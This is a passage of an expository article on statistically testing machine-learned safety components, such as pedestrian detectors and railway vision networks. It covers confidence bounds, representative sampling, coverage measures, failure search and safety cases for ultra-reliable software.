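By the same equation, if the detector misses nothing in *n* encounters, the upper limit on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety recommends the 3/*n* version. The bound applies to both patients and neural networks because it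 depends only on how the cases were drawn.

### Allowing for a few misses

A test that permits no misses rejects many good detectors. In the first town of the earlier example, the detector misses 0.93 encounters per 1,000 and so meets the requirement, but it would get through 2,995 encounters without a miss only about 6 per cent of the time. The tester can tolerate a miss if she makes the test longer. If she allows one, a detector can pass either with no misses or with exactly one, which could happen in any of the *n* encounters, so the condition becomes

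(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For *p* = 1/1,000, this requires about 4,740 encounters. The table also shows how good a detector must be to pass nine times out of ten.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Miss rate at which a detector passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

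All four tests protect the public equally well against a detector that misses more than 1 in 1,000. The shortest test costs the least to run, but a manufacturer can count on passing it only if the detector's miss rate is 28 times lower than the required limit.

The general method is the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. After *x* misses in *n* encounters, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *x* or fewer misses would occur 5 per cent of the time. For example, a detector that misses two encounters in 4,000 has an observed rate of 0.5 per 1,000, but its upper limit is about 1.6 per 1,000, so the result does not support the claim. Many textbook intervals use the normal distribution as an approximation. The most common of these fails when there are no misses, because it gives a margin of error of zero. *How many to sample*, which applies these methods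 to animal welfare, recommends exact intervals for rates close to zero.

The tester has to choose a row of the table before she starts. Suppose she plans 2,995 encounters, sees a miss, and extends the test to 4,740, then to 6,300 if there is a second miss. A detector whose miss rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000 now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

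### What "95 per cent confidence" means

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the method. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, drawing new encounters each time, the upper limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this detector meets the requirement, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading confidence statements that way.

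This example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 detectors. Ninety miss slightly more than 1 encounter in 1,000, and the other 10 miss only 1 in 28,000. In a test of 2,995 encounters with no misses allowed, four or five of the 90 bad detectors pass by luck, along with nine of the 10 good ones. About a third of the detectors that pass don't meet the requirement, although the laboratory has done everything correctly. To calculate the probability that a particular detector is good enough, the laboratory would also need evidence about it from before the test.

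### Why the proportions have to match real use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an example to show what happens when testers do not sample at random. A company sells a classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and the company promises customers in Germany an accuracy of 90 per cent. Two experienced testers each check it on 1,000 images.

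| Test data | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Use in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The results differ because the testers chose different mixtures of cats and dogs, not because either made a mistake in scoring. With a million images each, in the same proportions, they would still report 94 and 86 per cent. Neither mixture matches Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs.

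Both testers could have found the right answer by weighting their results with the operational profile, as in the example of the two towns. In symbols, the failure rate in use is

*θ* = Σ *wᵢθᵢ*,

where *θᵢ* is the failure rate in situation *i* and *wᵢ* is that situation's share of real use. For the classifier, 4/7 × 95 + 3/7 × 85 gives 90.7 per cent.

Weighting lets a manufacturer reuse a test in a new place, but the result becomes less certain. Suppose the detector had 10,000 encounters in the first town, 1,000 of them on rainy nights, and missed five of those 1,000. Rainy nights make up 20 per cent of encounters in the second town, so the same 1,000 must now represent a fifth of the total. The exact upper limit for five misses in 1,000 is about 10.5 per 1,000, and a fifth of that is 2.1 per 1,000, twice what the requirement allows for all conditions together. Wiesbrock likewise notes that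 reweighting changes the statistical significance of a result. Weighting also cannot make up for situations missing from the original test.

Testers can also deliberately pick some kinds of case more often than they occur in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) describes an earlier method that selects cases the model is likely to get wrong, yet gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy in use. Such methods work because testers know how much they oversampled each kind of case and reduce its weight to match.

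The best allocation gives each situation a number of tests proportional to *wᵢ*√(*θᵢ*(1 − *θᵢ*)), which statisticians call Neyman allocation. In the first town, it would assign 27 per cent of the encounters to rainy nights instead of 10 per cent, and the tester would need about 29 per cent fewer encounters for the same precision. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) recommends this approach, with a first round of random tests to estimate the rates, but its printed formula omits the square root. With that formula, 54 per cent of the tests would go to rainy nights, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from testing in proportion to use.

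### Generating a representative sample from a model

Drawing encounters at random from real driving is simple in principle, but a manufacturer may need the result before any car is on the road. Wiesbrock proposes drawing test cases from a statistical model of the operating domain instead, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain, their properties and how they are related. His main example is a self-driving train, so the list includes tracks, signals, road crossings, stations and weather. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Every combination of classes is one kind of situation, and the model assigns it a probability.

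Nobody could fill in the probabilities of all these combinations by hand, so Wiesbrock asks engineers for two simpler things: how often each class occurs on its own, and roughly how properties depend on each other. Engineers can often find the individual frequencies, such as the share of days with heavy rain, in public statistics. Dependencies can be strict, for instance that it does not snow in hot weather, or loose, such as the tendency of temperature to rise towards midday and fall again. In the loose case, engineers can set how closely temperature follows this pattern. An algorithm then searches for combination probabilities that preserve the individual frequencies and fit the dependencies as closely as possible.

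Dependencies between conditions can decide whether a detector passes. In the first town, 30 per cent of encounters happen in rain and 40 per cent at night. An engineer who assumed that rain and darkness were independent would calculate that 12 per cent of encounters happen on rainy nights, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If the engineer calculated the other shares in the same way, the detector's overall rate would be 1.004 misses per 1,000 instead of 0.93, and it would appear to fail a requirement that it meets.

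To produce a test, the software first draws an abstract case, such as a regional line with five sections, a car on a crossing road and light rain. It then picks a concrete value within each class, for example 87 kilometres per hour for a "fast" speed of 50 to 150. A simulator turns the result into images for the system under test. Annotators don't need to label the images because the simulator stores the position of every object. But the images must resemble what a real camera would record.

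Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide each property. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until all cases within a class are likely to have the same failure rate. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that any approximation of real use is better than none. That is reasonable when the detector is far from the limit. Near the limit, a small error in the approximation can change whether the detector passes, as in the example of the rainy nights. The confidence bound doesn't account for this error because it covers only random variation in sampling.

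The experimental support so far is modest. Wiesbrock and Großmann report a trial with a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, such as their clothing. Its developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that weighted every combination of attributes equally produced a clearly different figure. Sets that reflected the frequency of each attribute came much closer, even when the experimenters had estimated the frequencies from public statistics and their own experience, and adding dependencies between attributes improved the match again. But the experimenters drew all these test sets from the network's training data, so the trial shows only that a rough model can reproduce the developers' figure, which may differ from the accuracy on a real street. Wiesbrock names a thorough trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

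### Deciding when to stop

With a representative source of cases, testers can calculate in advance when they will have enough. Wiesbrock's rule takes into account both ways in which a test can go wrong, rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the lower rate that the developers expect. The number of cases is then

*n* ≥ (*a*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²,

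where *a* and *b* are values from the normal distribution that depend on how often the tester will tolerate each kind of mistake. For the pedestrian detector, *p*₀ is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developers expect 1 in 2,000, and the tester accepts a 20 per cent risk of rejecting such a detector (*a* = 0.84) but only a 5 per cent risk of accepting one at the limit (*b* = 1.64). The formula gives about 20,000 encounters, and an exact binomial calculation then allows at most 12 misses.

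Testers need to check which risks the error rates α and β refer to. Many fields customarily set α at 5 per cent and β at 20 per cent. Wiesbrock defines α as the risk of rejecting a good system, which makes β the risk of accepting a bad one, so a tester who used the customary values would pass a detector at the limit one time in five.

The error rates in the 2024 paper are looser still. To check a developer's claim of a 5 per cent failure rate, give or take half a percentage point, Wiesbrock and Großmann require at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. A system that fails in 5.5 per cent of cases would pass about half the time. At 95 per cent confidence, 513 failures in 9,326 tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5.9 per cent. The rule may be good enough for checking a developer's figure, but a safety requirement needs a stricter one.

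### When the cases are not independent

The calculation (1 − *p*)ⁿ is valid only if the results of the test cases are independent. Successive video frames break this condition, so a bound calculated from them is far too low. Suppose a team tests a detector on 3,000 frames without a miss and claims a bound of 1 in 1,000 per frame. The frames come from 30 clips of 100 frames each. Each clip shows one street, one kind of weather and the same few people, so its frames tend to give similar results.

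Statisticians measure this similarity by the correlation *ρ* between results from the same clip. It is 0 if two frames from one clip are no more alike than frames from different clips, and 1 if all frames in a clip give the same result. For clips of *m* frames, correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, so the *n* frames are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. A clean result on 59 independent cases supports a bound of about 1 in 20, fifty times weaker than the team's claim. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the bound after a clean result, but it shows the scale of the problem.

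Defenders of random sampling can reply that the team sampled the wrong unit, and should randomly draw many clips or, better still, many separate drives. At this correlation, a clip of 100 frames counts for about two independent cases, and so does a clip of 10,000, because no clip can count for more than 1/*ρ*. Ten frames already count for 1.8. The team would need about 1,500 clips to support its claim, and could avoid most of the labelling by using only a few frames from each.

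The reply works only if the team knows how strongly frames within a clip are correlated, and a test with no misses can't show whether misses would come singly or in runs. The team has to assume a correlation based on earlier tests or, more cautiously, count each clip as a single case. For 30 clips, the cautious approach gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10 on the miss rate per clip.

Counting encounters instead of frames removes the most obvious source of correlation, but encounters on the same drive still share a camera, a route and the weather. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the right unit for self-driving cars is the scenario, the trip or the whole mission, and say the answer depends on how the data were collected. They also note that software updates and changing surroundings can alter the failure rate during a test. They think the simple model can still be a useful approximation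 if the assessor justifies its assumptions for the chosen unit.

### What one overall rate hides

A perfectly random sample can still conceal a dangerous weakness, because a rare situation hardly affects the average. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate account for each situation. Their method, also called CUBICS, divides the operating domain by conditions such as weather and time of day. For each combination it counts the successes *r* and failures *s* of the component, and calculates

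expected success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The added numbers represent a neutral starting assumption of one success and one failure. With no data, the expected rate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As results accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks towards 0 and the starting assumption stops mattering. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possible situations according to their probability. If the weather is 80 per cent likely to be rain, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the account for rain and 0.2 to the account for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the accounts into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

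Herd and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, which they trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled images from American roads. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images and counted each labelled person as one trial. They measured recall, the share of people that the detector finds.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
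|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

These figures count every labelled person in single images, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they cannot be compared with a requirement per encounter. They matter here because they show the contrast between situations. The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, but those 22 make up less than one in a thousand of the people in the test. If it had missed all 22, the pooled recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

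Herd and colleagues call for more testing in fog at dawn or dusk before deployment because there is so little evidence for those conditions. The existing evidence already points clearly to a weakness. An exact 95 per cent interval for 5 out of 22 people runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the pooled 65 per cent. The main doubt is whether the results are independent, since several of the 22 people may appear in the same foggy image. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night.

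The method's starting assumption had little effect on its estimates. When the experimenters replaced the neutral assumption with a pessimistic or an optimistic one, the expected recall in fog moved only between 0.217 and 0.283, and in clear daylight it hardly moved at all. Wrong weather labels distorted the estimates more. As the experimenters counted more clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog rose and the differences between situations shrank. From a single observation, a truck that the detector missed on a foggy night, CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple percentage would be zero.

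For people, CUBICS gives the same overall recall as the pooled calculation, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, which widens the margin of error from 0.6 to about 2.8 percentage points either way. Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled figure can be overconfident because it assumes constant conditions. With a genuinely random sample, however, the pooled calculation does not need that assumption. Each draw selects a situation and then succeeds or fails, so its overall chance of failure is the weighted average *θ*, and the number of failures follows the binomial distribution however much the situations differ. The wider margin makes sense when engineers are unsure how often each situation will occur on the road, but it does not show that random sampling gives the wrong margin for the average.

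The separate accounts matter when a limit on the average failure rate is the wrong requirement. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss a person on the railway in at most 1 of 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 of 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 1 of 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face 200 times the risk of people with light skin and twice the risk the requirement allows. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately and drawing a representative sample within each.

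Random sampling still works well with this change, but it requires more encounters. If the pedestrian detector had to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 in each of its four conditions, the tester would need 2,995 encounters without a miss in each, or 11,980 in total. A plain random sample in the first town would need about 30,000 encounters to include enough on rainy nights, so she would do better to collect those deliberately. The detector, which misses 1 in 200 on rainy nights, would almost certainly fail. Finer divisions soon become impractical to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, which would take about 3 million encounters to test to the same standard, so the manufacturer has to decide which situations are dangerous enough to need their own limit.

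## The view that tests should cover the domain and search for failures

To set a separate limit for each dangerous situation, a manufacturer must first know which situations are dangerous, and random sampling is a slow way to find out. A wheelchair user crossing in heavy rain at night, for example, might make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. A random sample of 2,995 encounters would have only a 26 per cent chance of including even one. A detector that misses every such person and nobody else would therefore pass the test about three times out of four. It would also meet the requirement, because it would miss only 0.1 people per 1,000 encounters.

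Many software engineers see testing as a search for failures. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines the testing of learned systems as any activity designed to reveal bugs. On this view, testers should include every kind of situation in the operating domain, however rare, and then look for situations where the system fails.

### Why an average is a poor guide to danger

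*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and two Google colleagues, 2021) argues against relying on averages because a test set that gives every example the same weight mostly measures performance on common cases. The score also leaves out context. Missing a stop sign is more dangerous when a cyclist is in the picture, but it counts as one error either way.

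Errors also differ in severity. Mistaking a cat for a dog is harmless, but mistaking a person for an animal is degrading. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend designing test cases for particular corner cases and assigning a severity to each. These test cases resemble the small tests that programmers write for the ways they expect code to fail.

Supporters of random sampling can partly answer this objection by weighting errors by severity and setting limits for separate groups, but only for groups that someone has thought of. The paper by Rostamzadeh and colleagues presents an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't show how many serious failures designed tests would find that a large random sample would miss.

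### Counting combinations of conditions

To cover a domain, testers first list its attributes and their possible values, much as Wiesbrock does for trains. Coverage is the share of the listed kinds of situation that the tests include at least once. With 10 attributes of 4 values each, there are

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

full combinations. At one test a minute, running them all would take almost two years without a break.

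Testers can cover pairs of values instead. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are only

45 × 16 = 720

pairs to cover. A single test case has one value for each attribute and so covers 45 pairs at once. At least 16 cases are necessary, because each case shows only one of the 16 combinations of, say, weather and time of day. No more than 102 are necessary. A case chosen at random has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any given pair, so there is always some case that covers at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing, and 720 × (15/16)¹⁰² is less than 1.

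Pairwise coverage rests on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. If the detector fails only when a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses in rain at night, a test set can include every pair of these conditions and still miss the failure because it never includes all three together. Covering every combination of three values would include this case, but it would lengthen the list from 720 items to 7,680.

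Covering a pair once also proves very little for a learned system. The detector in the earlier example misses 1 in 200 encounters on rainy nights, so it passes a single rainy-night test 99.5 per cent of the time. Testers need 598 such encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021), a draft guide from the research project KI-LOK, accordingly recommends running many similar tests for each requirement and evaluating the results statistically. This is still feasible for pairs, because about 9,600 well-balanced cases would include each of the 720 pairs 600 times.

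### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Coverage also depends on where the operating domain ends. Engineers usually write down a range for each attribute, but they find it harder to specify how the attributes limit each other, such as how a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from records of past operation instead. Around each recorded condition *i* they place a bell-shaped function *αᵢ*, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into one score,

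*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α_N*(*x*)),

which is close to 1 if the condition *x* lies near at least one record. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using records they have held back, so that it excludes no more than a stated share of valid conditions, such as 10 per cent.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried their method on two components of an aircraft collision avoidance system. For the vertical component, they marked one region of conditions as forbidden. They compared their method with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from the forbidden region, and the new method accepted 4.2 per cent. When they also gave the method examples of forbidden conditions, its error fell to 0.55 per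 cent.

However, the derived domain was too small. With the threshold set for 10 per cent, it left out 41 per cent of the valid test conditions for the vertical component and 54 per cent for the horizontal one, because the records did not reach large parts of the true domain. This is a drawback for anyone using the derived boundary to define the domain, but testers can compare the boundary with the domain that experts wrote down to find where they have no data and need new tests. Christensen and colleagues warn that their boundary shows where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If aircraft have often flown in a dangerous condition, that condition lies inside the boundary.

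### Searching for failures

Testers can also use the system's answers to decide what to try next, or start from one image and look for a small change that makes the system fail. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should leave the answer the same, such as adding light rain or, as in the earlier test, shifting a pedestrian slightly to the right. If nobody has labelled the image, the tester can only compare the two answers, so a detector that misses the pedestrian both times passes. A label lets the tester catch this error, and the same label applies to every altered version. The tester must keep the change mild, because in heavy enough rain a human driver would not see the pedestrian either.

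With access to the network's parameters, the tester can calculate the most damaging change. The fast gradient sign method computes a new image

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*)),

where *L* measures the network's error. The gradient ∇*L* shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error, and every pixel then moves a small step *ε* in that direction. Grossmann and colleagues observe that search-based testing originally looked for extreme cases, such as inputs that make a program run slowly, and that for learned systems it has shifted towards deliberate disturbances of this kind. They are a serious concern if someone might attack the system. They tell engineers less about ordinary driving, since rain and dirt are unlikely to produce such a precise pattern.

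Scenario search varies whole situations in a simulator. If the situation is a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car, the variables might be her walking speed, when she steps out and where a van is parked. The software runs a hundred random combinations and records how close the car comes to her in each. It keeps the runs where the car came closest, varies them slightly and simulates them again, repeating this until some near misses become collisions.

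Such a search can easily return many versions of the same collision. Many tools use Pareto optimisation, which pursues several goals at once, such as a small distance and a high speed, and keeps the scenarios that no other scenario beats on every goal. *Can Search Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure Revealing* presents a theoretical argument that this approach is inadequate for covering all the regions in which a system fails. Its experiments with two common algorithms, on an automated valet parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits, support the argument. To learn where a system fails, a tester should therefore also reward scenarios that differ from the failures already found.

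Adaptive stress testing adds probabilities to the search. A learning algorithm controls the car's surroundings step by step, choosing how the pedestrian moves and how much noise the sensors pick up. Among the simulated runs that end in a collision, it looks for the one with the highest value of

Σ log *p*(*dₜ*),

where *p*(*dₜ*) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*. A collision that needs one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores higher than one that needs five independent errors of 1 in 10 each, which occur together only once in 100,000 runs. Engineers thus see the more plausible failures first, and waste less time on pedestrians who leap sideways at sprinting speed. The ranking is only as good as the probabilities they enter.

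### Stop signs in snow and railway tracks in fog

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine coverage and search in one process. The tester first chooses a measure of the quality of the test data, such as pairwise coverage, and identifies the kind of defect it can expose. She then measures the existing test set and adds data where it falls short of a target. She keeps the new data if the system does worse on it. She can then repeat the process with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

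They tried this on two image-processing networks. The first recognises stop signs, using a German collection of traffic sign images in 43 classes. The second marks the railway track and other objects in images taken from trains and trams. Its score is the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by the area the two cover together, and averaged over object types.

| Network and measure | Original test images | Altered images |
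|---|---|---|
| Stop signs: share missed | 3.33% | 32.6% with artificial snow |
| Stop signs: share missed | 3.33% | 98.33% with synthetic images that fill gaps in neuron coverage |
| Railway: average overlap | 57.68% | 43.87% with artificial fog |
| Railway: average overlap | 57.89% | under 5% with random pixel noise |

In 25.82 per cent of attempts, applying the fast gradient sign method repeatedly to images in the traffic sign collection made the network report a stop sign that was not there.

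The snow result supports the argument against averages. If it snowed on 2 per cent of occasions, the overall share of missed signs would rise only from 3.3 to 3.9 per cent, although the network misses signs almost ten times as often in snow. The railway result shows how a high coverage figure can mislead. The test images covered 712 of the 714 listed pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of foggy images did not lower the coverage. Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image is enough to count a critical situation as covered.

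The weakness of their rule for keeping new data is that any change that ruins an image also lowers the score. An image built to produce unusual neuron patterns may not look like anything a camera would record, so the 98.33 per cent is little evidence about stop signs on real roads. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) judge generated test images by the defects they reveal, whether they look natural, and whether they lead to a wide variety of answers. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that testers must check whether artificial disturbances can occur in the operating domain. They altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones, and they leave open whether synthetic data are an adequate substitute.

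They also added a runtime monitor, which rejects images that produce unfamiliar patterns inside the network. The network missed 7.9 per cent of stop signs in the snow images that the monitor let through, compared with 32.6 per cent without the monitor. The monitor hardly helped against the deliberate attacks, where the error rate only fell to about 22 per cent. Its drawback is that the car needs another way to recognise a stop sign whenever it rejects an image.

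### Does neuron coverage predict failures?

Programmers often measure which lines of code their tests have run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, applies this idea to neural networks. A neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and coverage is the share of neurons that are covered. Later versions divide each neuron's output into ranges or look at groups of neurons. The analogy is loose, since a neuron does not have a fault of its own as a line of code does, and a network can give a wrong answer using only neurons that earlier tests have covered.

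The measure is useful to testers only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined this on image classifiers. The researchers grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained a network on 85 per cent of the images in a group. One network then correctly classified an average of 67 per cent of the remaining images in that group, but only 28 per cent of the images in other groups, so the groups seem to reflect different faults.

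They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes and calculated the correlation between the ranking by coverage and the ranking by faults found, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For basic neuron coverage on four of the networks, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 and was statistically significant in only 2 of 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. Geometric diversity, which measures how widely the images differ and ignores the network's neurons, did better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, but it is still a weak guide to how many faults a test set will find.

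*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-guided methods find fewer defects than gradient-based ones. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods had found, so the two approaches may expose different weaknesses. For systems that learn by trial and error, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study that found no clear relation between high neuron coverage and good play in a simple driving game.

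Newer measures have not settled the matter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced a measure called NLC, based on how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, and reported that it tracks a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showing that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. With the same four tests, starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent.

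Kim and colleagues also question the assumption that a test set revealing more faults must have higher coverage. A set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested. They therefore recommend mixing ordinary, borderline, extreme and adversarial cases.

*Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on five language models. Inputs designed to cause errors increased coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly responded to novelty. They reflected variety better, and in 30 of 33 configurations they correctly reflected how many categories of input a test set contained. Using coverage to guide the generation of test inputs increased the number of failures by less than 5 per cent. A high neuron coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that a test set would have exposed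 a detector's faults, and testers can check the set's variety with less effort by looking at the attributes of the images.

### A count of failures is not a failure rate

The main objection to this view is that the number of failures a search finds does not show how often the system will fail in use. Suppose a search finds 40 failures in one detector and a single failure in another. The first detector fails only with pedestrians carrying large mirrors, who appear in 1 of 10 million encounters, so it easily meets the requirement. The second fails whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus, which happens in 1 of 500 encounters, twice the permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The count also depends on effort, because a team with more computing time will usually find more failures in the same detector. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that the detector is good,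 since a poor search may have missed them.

A single failure also doesn't show that the detector breaks its requirement. Some methods can estimate a failure rate from failures found by searching, but they require an estimate of how likely each failure is in real use.

Supporters of searching can accept all of this, because they want failures that give developers something specific to improve. Developers can't learn what to change from a rate of 1.41 misses per 1,000. Sahu and Carlan present their process as a complement to random testing.

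Searching for failures can also reveal gaps in the description of the domain, which random sampling may depend on. A representative sample generated from the railway network's list of weather labels would have contained no fog either, so its confidence bound would have held only for a railway without fog. Once a search has revealed the gap, the engineers can add fog to the description, collect foggy images, retrain the network and measure the failure rate on a new random sample. Alternatively, they can exclude fog from the operating domain, but then the train needs a reliable way to recognise fog and hand over control.

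## The view that test results are only one part of a safety argument

A manufacturer can test directly whether a detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, because about 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough. Other safety requirements are far stricter. The figure people quote most often in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not find this excessive, since it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the same calculation as for the detector, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence in that rate needs

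−ln 0.05 / (1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 3,000,000,000

hours of operation without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete them.

When a requirement is this strict, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system and what happens when one of its components fails. Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results support particular claims in that argument, and an assessor judges the argument as a whole.

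### Two shortcuts that do not work

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways to reach such low rates with less testing. One is to extrapolate from debugging, which they tried with records from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. After the first repair, one program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs, but after the sixth it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000. A flight control system that processes ten inputs a second, and may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, must fail on no more than about 3 in a million billion inputs. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would reach that level after 23 repairs, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years, on average, before the 23rd bug appeared. For the six programs in the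 experiment, the estimates range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that finding and fixing bugs improves a program more slowly over time, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their analysis of the testing of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They add that a repair can introduce a new bug, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

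The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If each version is wrong on 1 in a million inputs and the versions fail independently, at least two of them are wrong together on about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

inputs. Engineers can test each version to the first figure, so they seem to obtain the second without testing for it.

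The calculation is valid only if failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so teams that work separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Two camera-based detectors from different suppliers may likewise both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat.

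An engineer can't establish independence with a short test either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. If the engineer then assumes independence, she calculates a system failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Ruling out joint failures at the required rate would take as long as testing the whole system as a black box.

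Littlewood and Strigini found limits in each of the other kinds of evidence they examined. A mathematical proof, for example, applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but in their view not one stronger by several orders of magnitude. They suggested designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be as reliable. Draft British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not allow claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

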